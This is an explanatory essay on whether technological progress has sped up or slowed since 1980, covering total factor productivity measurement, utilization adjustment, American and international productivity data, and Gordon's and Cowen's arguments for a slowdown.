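# Has technological progress sped up or slowed down since 1980? The evidence of growth and productivity data

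## What the question means and how technological progress is measured

To economists, technological progress is any improvement in methods that lets people produce more, or better, from the same work and equipment. They disagree about whether it has slowed, held steady or sped up since about 1980. For much of that time American productivity grew more slowly than in the decades after the Second World War, and many economists take this as a sign that technological progress has slowed. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that the American slowdown appears only because economists compare the record with the wrong benchmark. Others expect progress to speed up sharply. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, say the world is on the threshold of perhaps its largest economic transformation since the Industrial Revolution. The latest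 American figures do not settle the question, partly because they differ. *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reports that output per hour had made solid gains in recent years, while the bank's own broader measure of productivity had grown only modestly.

### Output, hours and total factor productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for changes in prices. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) reports that American real GDP rose 2.1 percent over the four quarters to mid-2026. A country's real GDP can rise because it has more people, so comparisons of living standards use GDP per person. GDP per person is still a poor guide to technology, since it also rises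 when a larger share of the population works or when people work longer hours.

Labour productivity, which is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked, avoids this problem, but it can rise without any new technology. If a bakery buys a second oven of the same model and keeps the same bakers, it will make more loaves per hour. Economists call this capital deepening, meaning a rise in capital per hour worked. If the bakers instead find a better way to use the oven they already have, output rises with the same labour and capital. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, then rises too. TFP is the usual proxy for technology. It is also called the Solow residual, after the economist Robert Solow, who in 1957 constructed a TFP series for the United States covering 1909 to 1949.

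Nobody observes TFP directly. Economists infer it by growth accounting, which divides the growth of output into the parts due to labour, to capital and to TFP:

**TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)**

The shares represent how strongly output responds to each input. If capital's share is 0.4, then 1 percent more capital adds about 0.4 percent to output. Statisticians cannot observe that response, so they estimate it from what each input costs. They reason that a firm trying to keep its costs down adds labour or capital until the last unit brings in only what it costs, so payments reflect contributions. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, describes the common shortcut of dividing total wages by GDP to get labour's share and assigning the rest to capital. This makes the shares sum to one, which assumes that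 doubling both inputs would double output. Where firms have the market power to charge well above their costs, income shares differ from true contributions, and the error becomes part of measured TFP.

Adding up hours worked counts an hour of a surgeon's work the same as an hour of a cashier's, so a better-trained workforce would be mistaken for better technology. The official American series therefore weights hours by the pay of workers of different age, education and sex. It also weights types of capital by what they would cost to rent. *A Quarterly, Utilization-Adjusted Series on Total Factor Productivity* (Fernald, 2014) explains that capital is weighted this way because a computer that lasts three or four years has to yield more each year, relative to its price, than an office building that may last 50.

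### The American figures for 2025

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the official TFP figures. Its main series covers private nonfarm business, which excludes government, nonprofit institutions, farms and the housing services that homeowners provide to themselves. The bureau's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that in 2025 output grew 2.6 percent, capital input 2.7 percent and labour input 1.1 percent. Combined inputs grew 1.7 percent and TFP 0.8 percent.

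The release does not print capital's share beside these figures, but they imply one. Combined input growth is a weighted average of 2.7 and 1.1, and for that average to come to 1.7, capital's weight must be (1.7 − 1.1) ÷ (2.7 − 1.1), or 0.375. Labour's is then 0.625, and the equation runs:

2.6 − (0.375 × 2.7) − (0.625 × 1.1) = 2.6 − 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.9

The published figure is 0.8, and rounding can account for the gap of a tenth of a point. For example, output growth of 2.56 percent and input growth of 1.74 percent would be published as 2.6 and 1.7, but the difference between them is only 0.82. The Bureau also divides an index of output by an index of inputs instead of subtracting growth rates, which lowers the result slightly. Because of rounding, any capital share from about 0.31 to 0.44 would fit the published numbers. As a cross-check, the Bureau attributes 0.9 percentage points of labour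 productivity growth to a 2.3 percent rise in capital per hour, which implies a share of about 0.39. A tenth of a point is an eighth of the year's TFP growth, and arguments about whether technology has sped up often depend on differences of a few tenths.

The same release also breaks down growth in labour productivity, or output per hour. In 2025 output grew 2.6 percent and hours grew 0.4 percent, so output per hour grew 2.2 percent. Capital deepening contributed 0.9 points, a more skilled workforce 0.4 and TFP 0.8, which again add up to a tenth less than the total because of rounding. In 2024 labour productivity had grown 3.0 percent, with 1.5 points from TFP. Most of the slowdown between the two years therefore came from TFP, but capital deepening and a more skilled workforce still supplied more than half of the 2025 gain.

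Some of the growth attributed to capital also reflects technology. Software and research count as capital in these accounts, and together with films, books and other artistic originals they contributed 1.6 percentage points of the 2.7 percent growth in capital input in 2024. When a firm buys a better program and produces more with it, growth accounting attributes much of the gain to capital. An investment boom around a new technology can therefore raise labour productivity well before TFP changes, or without TFP changing much.

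### What TFP contains besides technology

TFP is a residual, so it includes everything that changes output without changing measured inputs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series shows TFP rising 3.9 percent in 2021, falling 1.1 percent in 2022 and rising 1.6 percent in 2023. The fall in 2022 must have had causes other than American firms losing technical knowledge.

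Productivity tends to rise in booms and fall in recessions. Fernald and Basu's *Why Is Productivity Procyclical?* sets out four possible reasons. Technology may arrive in bursts that set off the booms. Some firms have increasing returns to scale, so their output grows faster than their inputs. Firms also increase utilization when orders are plentiful, working their existing staff and machines harder. Finally, workers and capital may move to firms where they produce more, a reallocation that raises total output even if no firm has improved.

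Reallocation can affect measured TFP over decades as well as over a business cycle. *Estimating Idea Production* discusses a model by the economist Charles Jones in which measured TFP is the stock of ideas multiplied by a term for how well the economy allocates its resources. If TFP grows 1 percent a year and better allocation accounts for 0.3 points of that, the stock of ideas grows 0.7 percent a year. If the economy stopped improving its allocation, TFP growth would slow even if the pace of invention stayed the same.

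Measurement error also distorts TFP growth. If a price index overstates inflation, measured growth in real output and TFP will be too low by the same amount. Errors in measuring capital or hours affect TFP growth in proportion to each input's share.

### The utilization adjustment

Utilization distorts short-run TFP more than the other impurities do. In a downturn, firms keep skilled workers they will need later, although they have less work for them, and cut shifts, leaving machines idle. Output falls but measured labour and capital hardly do, so TFP drops. To correct for this, Fernald built a quarterly series for the San Francisco Fed, using a method he had developed with Susanto Basu and Miles Kimball.

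No survey in the data records how hard people work or how many hours a machine runs, but the data do include hours per worker. Hiring people and installing machines is slow and costly, so a firm that suddenly needs more output will lengthen the working day, ask for more effort and add shifts, all at about the same time. Hours per worker can therefore serve as a proxy for effort and machine time.

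To turn the proxy into a number, the researchers first use annual data to estimate how much extra output accompanies a 1 percent rise in hours per worker in each industry, beyond what the measured inputs explain. They base this estimate on changes in demand so that they don't mistake a real improvement in technique for harder work. Fernald then takes quarterly hours per worker in each industry and removes the long-run trend, since a gradual shortening of the working week is not a fall in effort. He multiplies what remains by the industry's estimate and adds up the results according to each industry's weight in the economy. The sum is the estimated change in utilization, and subtracting it from TFP growth gives utilization-adjusted TFP growth.

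Readers can follow the last step quarter by quarter on the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) page, updated in August 2026. All figures are annualized growth rates in percent.

| | 2025 Q3 | 2025 Q4 | 2026 Q1 | 2026 Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 4.55 | 2.33 | 0.08 | 1.20 |
| TFP | 3.52 | 1.02 | 0.18 | −0.34 |
| Utilization | 1.16 | 0.72 | 2.32 | 1.85 |
| Utilization-adjusted TFP | 2.35 | 0.30 | −2.13 | −2.19 |

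In the second quarter of 2026, for instance, TFP growth of −0.34 percent minus utilization growth of 1.85 percent gives utilization-adjusted TFP growth of −2.19 percent. Over the four quarters, labour productivity grew about 2 percent, TFP grew 1.1 percent and utilization-adjusted TFP fell 0.42 percent. All three measures cover the same businesses in the same year, but someone who looked at only one could conclude that American productivity was healthy, middling or shrinking, depending on the measure.

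The last of these is still imperfect, because the quarterly adjustment removes only utilization and does not correct for returns to scale, market power or reallocation between industries. An annual version of the method tries to make those corrections, but the detailed industry data it needs arrive too late for a quarterly series.

The estimate of utilization is also less precise than its two decimal places suggest. Kurmann and Sims (2019), in *Revisions in Utilization-Adjusted TFP and Robust Identification of News Shocks*, compared successive editions of Fernald's series over the same quarters, from 1947 to 2007. The correlation between quarterly growth in the 2007 edition and in the editions from 2014 onwards was below 0.6. They traced most of the change to Fernald's switch in 2014 to a different statistical filter for removing the trend in hours per worker. The correlation between adjusted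 TFP growth and output growth fell from 0.53 in the 2007 edition to 0.07 in the 2016 edition. Average growth over the six decades changed little, from 1.49 to 1.42 percent a year. The adjusted series is therefore much more reliable over a decade than over four quarters, and the negative readings for early 2026 are weak evidence about technology.

Trigari, Comin and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring TFP*, adjust for utilization differently, using surveys of firms as a proxy. They also allow for profits, which the standard method assumes away. For the United States since the early 1990s, they find higher TFP growth overall and a more gradual slowdown than the standard series show. The choice of method can therefore affect the long-run record too.

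### What "accelerating" can mean

People who agree on the numbers can still disagree about whether progress is accelerating, because "accelerating" has at least three meanings in this debate. It can mean that the absolute gain, in dollars of output per hour for example, is larger each year than the year before. Some people use it for growth at a constant percentage rate, because compounding makes the curve bend upwards. Boppart and Klenow (2026) estimate in *Growth* that American GDP per person has grown about 1.5 percent a year for 200 years, which amounts to a roughly twentyfold increase. It can also mean that the growth rate itself is rising, for example from 1 percent a year to 2 percent.

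Output per hour can rise by a larger amount each decade while its growth rate falls. Suppose it starts at 100 and reaches 130 after ten years, 165 after twenty and 205 after thirty. The gains per decade are 30, 35 and 40, but the growth rates per decade are 30, 27 and 24 percent.

The American record may look much like this, and it is the basis of Philippon's objection. In the long-run data he uses, TFP starts at 1 in 1947 and rises by about 0.0245 every year. Its growth rate is therefore 2.45 percent at first, but halves after about 40 years, when TFP has doubled. Capital also accumulates, so output per hour rises by ever larger amounts even as its growth rate slowly falls. Philippon fitted both a straight line and a constant-percentage curve to the years 1947 to 1983 and used each to predict 1984 to 2019. The straight line came close, while the curve's predictions were far too high. In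 *Is Growth Additive?* (2026), Jones, López-Salido and Philippon tested the idea more formally on American data back to 1890 and again found that constant steps forecast TFP better than constant percentages.

Under both descriptions, the percentage growth rate of TFP has fallen. The fall is puzzling if TFP is expected to grow by a constant percentage each year, but not if it is expected to grow by a constant amount. The straight-line trend also broke around 1930, when the yearly increases became much larger, and it fits some series less well than others. Fernald attributes part of the growth to a better-educated workforce, and in his data Philippon finds some slowdown even against a straight line.

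From here on, "accelerating" means that the growth rate is rising and "slowing" means that it is falling, unless stated otherwise. People who predict that a technology will transform the economy are predicting acceleration in this demanding sense. Such an acceleration can be temporary. For example, a new method that raises TFP by 5 percent in total and takes ten years to spread adds about half a percentage point a year to growth for a decade and nothing afterwards.

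### From one technology to the whole economy

Engineers and economists often misunderstand each other because a large advance in one activity can have little effect on aggregate productivity. Under Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, a productivity gain in one activity raises aggregate TFP by roughly that gain times the activity's sales as a share of GDP. If an activity with sales equal to 4 percent of GDP becomes 25 percent more productive, aggregate TFP rises by about 1 percent. The same gain in an activity with sales equal to 0.1 percent of GDP raises aggregate TFP by about 0.025 percent, which is too small to show up in rounded figures.

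The theorem assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale, and it is exact only for small changes. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extends it to large changes, whose effect on output depends heavily on how easily buyers can substitute one product for another and on how industries supply each other. The weights can also change a lot. In a chart from Baqaee and Farhi's work, reproduced in the NBER's *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, the weight for crude oil rises from around 2 percent in 1970 to about 7.5 percent around 1980, then falls to about 1 percent by 1999. By the theorem, a 10 percent change in the crude oil industry's productivity would change output by about 0.2 percent at the 1970 weight and 0.75 percent at the 1980 weight.

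A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, is used across most of the economy and prompts further inventions, so its effect is not limited by the small weight of any one activity. Philippon connects the break around 1930 with the large-scale adoption of electricity, and finds earlier breaks in British growth, between 1650 and 1700 and again around 1830, that match historians' accounts of industrialization. Such technologies can take a long time to reach ordinary users. The San Francisco Fed (2026) recounts that AI took nearly 70 years, from the field's beginnings to 2022, when ChatGPT and similar systems became available to anyone.

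Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AI could be a general-purpose technology, as computing is, and still change the economy far less than that. Writers sometimes describe transformative AI by what it can do. Agrawal and colleagues, for example, gave the contributors to their volume a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He wrote of a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of systems at or above the level of the best human minds in nearly every field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by the same three economists, also defines it by its results, measured by the growth of TFP. AI could meet the first definition without meeting the second, since very capable systems might exist for years before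 they changed the growth rate of anything. Growth and productivity data can test only the definition by results.

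## Growth and productivity from 1980 to 2026 in the United States, other rich countries and the world

American productivity growth since the pandemic has been close to its postwar average. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in nonfarm business grew 2.3 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5 percent a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019 and an average of 2.2 percent since 1947. Over six and three-quarter years, growth of 2.3 rather than 1.5 percent a year adds about 5 percent to output per hour.

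Growth rates over shorter periods are much less reliable. The Bureau first estimated that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, then revised the figure to 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020. Over the four quarters through that quarter, output per hour grew 2.4 percent.

Most of the pickup since 2019 must have come from industries other than manufacturing. Manufacturing output per hour has grown 0.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 0.1 percent a year in 2007–19 and an average of 2.0 percent since 1987. The Bureau measures manufacturing output differently from the output of nonfarm business as a whole, so the figures for the two are not strictly comparable.

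### The American record by period

Economists usually divide American growth since the Second World War into fast growth until about 1973, slow growth until about 1995, a boom until about 2004, slow growth again until the pandemic, and the years since. Some of the published averages in the table below start or end a year or two away from these dates. All figures are in percent per year.

| Period | Sector | Output per hour | TFP |
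|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–73 | Private nonfarm business | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 1973–81 | Private nonfarm business | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| 1981–97 | Private nonfarm business | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 1997–2005 | Private nonfarm business | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 2005–18 | Private nonfarm business | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 2019–25 | Private nonfarm business | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 1996–2004 | Business, including farms | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 2005–22 | Business, including farms | 1.5 | 0.5 |
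| 2023 to mid-2026 | Business, including farms | 2.5 | 0.7 |

The private nonfarm rows are official figures, and the first is an average of two shorter periods. The row for 2019–25 comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest TFP release, and the earlier ones come from an older edition of the accounts. The last three rows are the San Francisco Fed averages that Li reports. Their TFP column excludes the effect of utilization, which the official figures include.

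Output per hour doubles in 24 years if it grows 2.9 percent a year, but takes 50 years at 1.4 percent. Total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for most of the large changes in this growth rate. From 1948–73 to 1973–97, growth in output per hour and TFP growth both fell by about 1.4 percentage points. After the boom ended in the mid-2000s, growth in output per hour fell by 1.9 points, of which TFP accounted for 1.3.

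It is less clear that faster TFP growth drove the recent pickup. Official figures show output per hour growing 0.7 percentage points faster in 2019–25 than in 2007–19, and TFP 0.4 points faster. In the San Francisco Fed's figures, output per hour has grown a full point faster since 2023 than in 2005–22, but TFP only 0.2 points faster. Most of the difference came from investment and from firms working their staff and machines harder. In both series, TFP growth remains far below its rate in the boom around 2000.

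### How the starting year changes the answer

U.S. productivity growth was already slow in 1980, the starting point of this comparison. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Changes in nonfarm business productivity, 1947-2008* (2009), dates the slowdown from the early 1970s through 1995. Gordon and Sayed (2024), in *A New Interpretation of U.S. Productivity Growth Dynamics, 1950-2023*, put growth in business output per hour at 1.7 percent a year in the 1980s. No earlier decade since 1889 had slower growth, and no later one did until the 2010s, when the rate was 1.1 percent.

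Productivity growth looks fairly flat since 1980, apart from a large bump around 2000, but the trend since 1950 is downward. The rate of 1.4 percent a year in 2005–18 was less than half that of 1948–73, which suggests a severe slowdown, but only slightly below the 1.7 percent of 1981–97. Growth of 2.2 percent a year in 2019–25 was likewise faster than in the 1980s and early 1990s but slower than in the 1950s and 1960s. TFP follows the same pattern, with growth of 1.0 percent a year in 2019–25, compared with 0.7 percent in 1981–97 and 1.9 percent in 1948–73.

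Fitting a smooth trend does not remove the problem. Gordon and Sayed estimate a trend with a statistical filter that excludes the productivity movements that accompany changes in unemployment. Their trend growth rate for business output per hour falls fairly steadily from the early 1950s to the early 1980s, so 1980 is near the end of a thirty-year decline. By the end of 2019 the rate was about 0.9 percent a year. A more common filter, which ignores unemployment, shows growth speeding up between the 1950s and the 1960s. Gordon and Sayed regard that as an error caused by the long expansion of the 1960s.

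The choice of dates also affects measured growth in the later decades. The Bureau usually measures from one business-cycle peak to the next to avoid comparing a boom with a recession. But the peaks of 1990, 2000 and 2007 split the productivity boom around 2000 between two periods. Output per hour grew 3.3 percent a year for most of a decade, but the official averages are only 2.2 percent for 1990–2000 and 2.7 percent for 2000–07.

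An average that starts just after a recession can understate productivity growth. In 2009, firms cut hours by far more than their output fell, and output per hour in the business sector jumped 6.6 percent. They then rehired workers gradually, so hours grew faster than they normally would for the same growth in output, which lowered measured productivity growth. Gordon and Sayed estimate that without this sequence, growth in 2010–19 would have been 1.9 percent a year instead of 1.1. An average that starts in 2010 includes the rehiring but leaves out the 2009 jump. The Bureau's average from the end of 2007 includes both, which helps to explain why it is higher, at 1.5 percent. The episode can explain much of the weakness of the 2010s, but even 1.9 percent would have been below the 2.4 percent average of 1950–2009.

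The pattern repeated in the pandemic, when business output per hour rose 5.6 percent in 2020 and then fell 0.5 percent a year over 2021 and 2022. An average that starts in 2023, such as the San Francisco Fed's 2.5 percent, is likely to be a little too high because it begins right after that fall. The Bureau's 2.3 percent is probably the better single number for the present period because it starts at the end of 2019 and so includes both the surge and the fall.

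### The slowdown in other rich countries

The boom around 2000 was mainly American, but growth was slow afterwards in other countries too. Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues (2022), in *Why is productivity slowing down?*, compared the decade up to 2005 with the years after it in five large economies. In all five, growth in output per hour fell by between 0.8 and 1.8 percentage points, which was roughly half or more of its earlier rate. The next table gives each economy's growth rates in percent a year and a growth-accounting breakdown of its slowdown in percentage points.

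| Country | Growth, 1996–2005 | Growth, 2006–17 | Slowdown | Due to TFP | Due to capital deepening | Due to workforce skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1.65 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.07 | −0.09 |
| Germany | 1.85 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Japan | 1.68 | 0.85 | 0.82 | −0.02 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| United Kingdom | 2.21 | 0.45 | 1.75 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| United States | 2.62 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.91 | 0.71 | −0.01 |

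The Japanese figures end in 2015 and the American ones begin in 1998. Small differences in annual growth had added up by 2017. If output per hour had kept growing at its earlier pace, GDP per person that year would have been about $12,600 higher than the actual $59,000 in the United States, and about £6,400 higher than the actual £27,500 in Britain.

Output per hour was still growing fairly fast in Europe and Japan in the 1980s, so its growth rate has trended downwards there since 1980, while in the United States it rose and then fell. The early slowdown in Europe and Japan may partly reflect the end of their catching up with the United States. But Goldin and colleagues found that these countries were not catching up between 1996 and 2005, so the end of catching up cannot explain why their growth slowed after 2005.

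Manufacturing is the only industry that contributed substantially to the slowdown in all five countries, with its share ranging from 21 percent in Britain to 47 percent in the United States. Other industries contributed substantially in only some countries, such as finance in Britain and the United States. Shifts of work and spending between industries explain little of the slowdown, except in Germany.

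Goldin and colleagues also tried to put numbers on the causes. For the United States, out of a slowdown of 1.61 points, they attribute about:

- 0.70 points to weaker capital deepening, which they split roughly equally between the financial crisis and longer-run changes in investment
- 0.38 points to slower gains from resources moving to firms that use them better
- 0.28 points to smaller benefits spilling over from firms' investment in intangible capital, meaning lasting assets without physical form, such as software and know-how
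- 0.21 points to worsening measurement error
- 0.13 points to slower growth in trade

The estimated causes add up to slightly more than the whole American slowdown, but this total is very uncertain. The low ends of the ranges add up to 15 percent of the slowdown and the high ends to 195 percent, and some of the causes overlap. Similar estimates account for only 0.54 points of France's slowdown of 0.99 percentage points, but for 2.05 points in Japan, where the slowdown was only 0.82. There is no estimate for slower technological progress, but the American total doesn't rule it out as a cause, because its effect could easily fit within ranges this wide.

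### Whether weaker investment was a separate cause

Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic (2023), in *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies*, find that weaker capital deepening explains little or none of the slowdown after 2007 in the United States and the large European economies. They cover the market economy, which leaves out government, education, health and real estate because countries measure these so differently. By contrast, Goldin and colleagues had attributed 44 percent of the American slowdown to weaker capital deepening.

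Much of this disagreement comes from the accounting. When technology improves more slowly, firms have less reason to buy new equipment, so slower TFP growth brings slower capital deepening with it. Ordinary growth accounting attributes that second effect to capital. Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic use a version that attributes it to TFP, by comparing capital with output instead of with hours:

**Labour productivity growth = (TFP growth ÷ labour's share) + (capital's share ÷ labour's share) × growth of the capital–output ratio + growth of workforce skill**

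If labour's share is 0.625 and TFP growth falls permanently by 1 percentage point, labour productivity growth in the standard growth model eventually falls by 1 ÷ 0.625, or 1.6 points, because the capital–output ratio stops changing in the long run. Ordinary accounting attributes 1 point of this fall to TFP and 0.6 to capital deepening. The alternative attributes all 1.6 points to TFP, because capital deepening slowed only as a result of slower TFP growth.

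If a shortage of credit had kept firms from buying equipment they wanted, capital would have fallen relative to output. Instead, in every country Fernald and colleagues examined, the capital–output ratio and workforce skill together added at least as much to growth in 2007–19 as in 1995–2007. They conclude that weak investment was mainly a symptom of the slowdown. This test is imperfect because a long slump also holds down output, which keeps the ratio up. Still, it suggests that the 0.70 points Goldin and colleagues assign to capital are an upper estimate of investment's own effect.

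The international data are unreliable. For continental Europe, both studies use EU KLEMS, a database that several institutes have rebuilt in turn. Fernald and colleagues compared five editions of it and found that German TFP growth for 1995–2007 ranged from 0.7 to 1.7 percent a year. The 2019 edition, which Goldin and colleagues used, gives the highest figure for each of the four countries compared. Estimates for single industries are even less reliable. When British statisticians began to adjust firms' purchases and sales separately for price changes, estimated TFP growth for 1997–2020 rose from 1.1 to 2.9 percent a year in manufacturing and fell from 0.7 to −0.4 percent in wholesale and retail trade. For the British market sector as a whole, it rose only from 0.5 to 0.6 percent. Such revisions affect the evidence for an overall slowdown much less than they affect any ranking of countries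 or industries.

### Europe's halted catch-up

A frontier economy already uses close to the best existing technology, so it cannot grow quickly by copying others. Fernald and colleagues treat the United States as the frontier because its market economy had the highest TFP of the large economies throughout the decades they cover. In market services, such as trade and finance, however, German TFP was above the American level in most years.

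TFP in the American market economy rose 14 percent between 1995 and 2007 but only 2 percent over the next twelve years. Europe did not catch up, although slower growth in the leading country should have made it easier to do so. Between 1995 and 2007, Britain had gained some ground on the United States, while France and Germany had kept pace with it. After 2007, Germany and Britain only matched the slower American growth, and French TFP was lower in 2018 than in 2007.

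Average TFP in Spain and Italy fell from 85 percent of the American level in 1995 to about 70 percent in 2018. One common explanation is that the introduction of the euro brought cheap foreign capital into southern Europe, and too much of it went to firms that used it badly.

The standard theory of growth, called conditional convergence, offers a reason why countries well below the American level slow down when America does, even though they still have plenty to copy. A country's laws, schools, taxes and markets determine how close it can get to the frontier, and it may settle at 80 percent of the leader's level. After that, it can grow only as fast as the leader does, because the methods it adopts each year are the ones that have recently become available. A slowdown at the frontier therefore reaches it after a delay.

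The dates fit this account, but not decisively. TFP peaked in the United States in 2006, before the financial crisis, and in France, Germany and Britain in 2007. A slowdown spreading from the frontier with a lag would have reached Europe at almost the same time as the effects of the crisis, so the two are hard to distinguish using European data alone. Fernald and colleagues lean towards a shared slowdown in trend, mainly because the American slowdown came first. They also found that output per hour in the United States, the European Union and Britain rose strongly in 2020, but by mid-2022 it was roughly back on its slow pre-pandemic path.

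### The world total and why catch-up is different

Countries far from the frontier can grow very fast without any new invention, so their rapid growth reflects the spread of existing technology rather than advances in the best technology. For example, a country where an hour of work produces a quarter of what it does at the frontier might import modern machines, move people from small farms into factories and adopt established management methods. If its output per hour grows 5 percent a year while the frontier's grows 1.5 percent, it will catch up in about 41 years. Its growth will then drop to 1.5 percent, even though invention has not slowed.

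World growth in total factor productivity (TFP) includes more than the TFP growth within individual industries. *World Productivity* (Fernald, Esfahani and Hobijn, 2022) calculated TFP growth for each industry in each country from 1996 to 2014, and how much each contributed to the world total. Its data covered 40 countries and at least 36 industries, which together produced about 80 percent of world GDP. The rest of world TFP growth came mostly from changes in where people worked and where capital was used.

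Those shifts are large enough to hide changes in productivity within industries. Suppose an hour of work produces $50 in a rich country and $5 in a poor one, and total hours worked are the same in both. Average output per hour is $27.50. If hours in the poor country then grow by 10 percent, the average falls by 4 percent, to about $26.40, although nobody has become less productive. From 1996 to 2014, hours grew faster in low-wage countries, which lowered measured world TFP growth. The size of this effect varied a great deal from year to year, and that variation accounted for most of the volatility in world TFP growth.

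TFP growth within industries was much steadier, contributing about 1.2 percentage points a year to world growth until 2008. The rich countries' contribution shrank in the early 2000s, but a growing contribution from emerging economies, above all China, made up for it. Emerging economies contributed more partly because their productivity grew faster and partly because their share of world output rose. If emerging economies grow 4 percent a year and rich ones 1 percent, for example, raising the emerging share of world output from 20 to 30 percent lifts average growth from 1.6 to 1.9 percent, even if no country grows faster. China's share of world output rose by 10 percentage points over the period.

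After 2008 the offset disappeared. The contribution of TFP growth within industries was slightly negative in 2008–10 and only weakly positive in 2011–14, as emerging economies slowed along with the rich ones. *The Global Productivity Slump*, by Eichengreen, Park and Shin, describes a similar decline using figures from the Conference Board, a business research group, in which world TFP growth averaged 1 percent a year in 1996–2006 and half a percent in 2007–12, and was around zero in 2014.

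Productivity growth in the frontier economies is better evidence than the world average of whether technological progress has slowed. As of 2007, the world total showed no slowdown, even though productivity growth in the rich countries had already weakened. World productivity growth can also fall while the best technology improves as fast as ever, because China has less left to copy or because more of the world's work is done in poor countries. Most of the debate among economists is about the American data.

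## The view that technological progress has slowed

TFP in American private business grew 1.9 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 and has averaged less than half that rate since. Many economists take these figures at face value and conclude that technology is improving more slowly than it used to. The best known, Robert Gordon of Northwestern University, argues that the fast growth of the mid-twentieth century was the exception and that nobody should have expected it to last.

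### The great inventions and the low-hanging fruit

For most of history there was hardly any economic growth. Gordon (2018), in *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*, cites research by the historian Stephen Broadberry and colleagues, who estimate that British income per person grew only 0.2 percent a year between 1270 and 1700. Gordon (2012), in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, suggests that the progress of the past 250 years could turn out to be a single episode, whereas economists since the 1950s have mostly assumed that growth will go on forever.

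Gordon divides that episode into three industrial revolutions. The first brought steam engines, cotton spinning and railways. The second began around 1870 and brought electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and indoor toilets. Later inventions such as aircraft and air conditioning extended it until about 1970. The third brought computers, the internet and mobile phones. Gordon credits the second with some eighty years of fast productivity growth, but the third with only a short revival between 1996 and 2004.

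Many of the gains of the second industrial revolution could happen only once. Running water freed households from carrying water from a well, and no later improvement to plumbing will save them as many hours. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet airliner by the late 1950s, and airliners fly no faster today. The move from farms to cities cannot be repeated either. These changes greatly raised output or comfort, and growth was fast while they spread. On this account, growth can slow even though engineers are as inventive as ever, because what is left to invent matters less. Gordon argues that since about 2000 much invention has gone into smaller and more capable devices for entertainment and communication, which do little for output per hour.

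To make the point, Gordon asks audiences to choose, the Bush Center recounts, between keeping everything invented before 2002, including running water and a Windows 98 laptop, and keeping everything invented since but giving up running water and indoor toilets. Audiences laugh because the choice is so easy. The exercise shows how valuable plumbing was, but it is weak evidence about the pace of progress, because plumbing took decades to spread and Gordon was comparing it with about ten years of invention.

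Gordon's forecast for the United States is gloomier than this argument alone would imply, because it adds six "headwinds": an ageing population, stalled education, inequality, globalization, energy and environmental costs, and debt. Gordon expects these to cut long-run growth to half or less of the 1.9 percent a year of 1860–2007, even if innovation continued at its pace of the two decades before 2007. Most of the headwinds have little to do with technology. In *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?* (2018), Gordon compares quarters with the same unemployment rate and finds that GDP growth fell from 3.2 percent a year in 1970–2006 to 1.4 percent in 2006–16. Slower productivity growth accounts for half of that fall, about 0.9 points, and only this half could be evidence about technology.

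Since the end of 2019, output per hour has grown at about its postwar average, which is faster than Gordon's thesis would suggest. But total factor productivity (TFP) has grown only about half as fast as it did in 1948–73, which is closer to what Gordon would expect.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, gave the slowdown its popular name in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). Cowen argues that Americans grew rich on "low-hanging fruit": free land, powerful inventions that had yet to spread through the economy, and large numbers of clever children with little schooling. About 6 percent of young Americans finished high school in 1900 and about 60 percent in 1960, and a country can make that jump only once. Cowen dates the stagnation from around 1973, when the growth of median family income slowed sharply. Median income is a poor gauge of technology, since it also depends on how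 income is distributed. Cowen also argues that the official figures may overstate recent growth, because they value much of government, health care and education by what it costs rather than by how much it benefits people.

Unlike Gordon, Cowen treats the stagnation as a plateau that a new set of powerful inventions could end. He predicts in the book's subtitle that America will eventually feel better.

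### The end of the computing boom

If computing raised growth only temporarily, the slowdown of the mid-2000s should show up mainly in the industries where computing had raised it. Fernald looked for this pattern in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* (2015). The rival explanations were that the financial crisis of 2007–08 damaged productivity, or that the earlier boom was an illusion created by the housing and credit bubble. A slowdown caused by the crisis should have begun with it. If the end of the bubble was the cause, the slowdown should have been worst in construction and finance, and in the states where house prices rose and fell the most.

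Fernald found that productivity growth slowed before the Great Recession, and that industry and state data did not support blaming the slowdown on the bubble in housing and finance. The slowdown was concentrated in industries that make information technology or use it intensively. Fernald concluded that growth had returned to about its normal pace of 1973–95 after nearly a decade of exceptional gains.

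For example, a retailer that reorganizes its warehouses, ordering and deliveries around computers gets several years of rising output per hour. Output per hour then stops rising until the retailer finds another reorganization as useful as the first. Fernald and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance how long the boost from computing would last.

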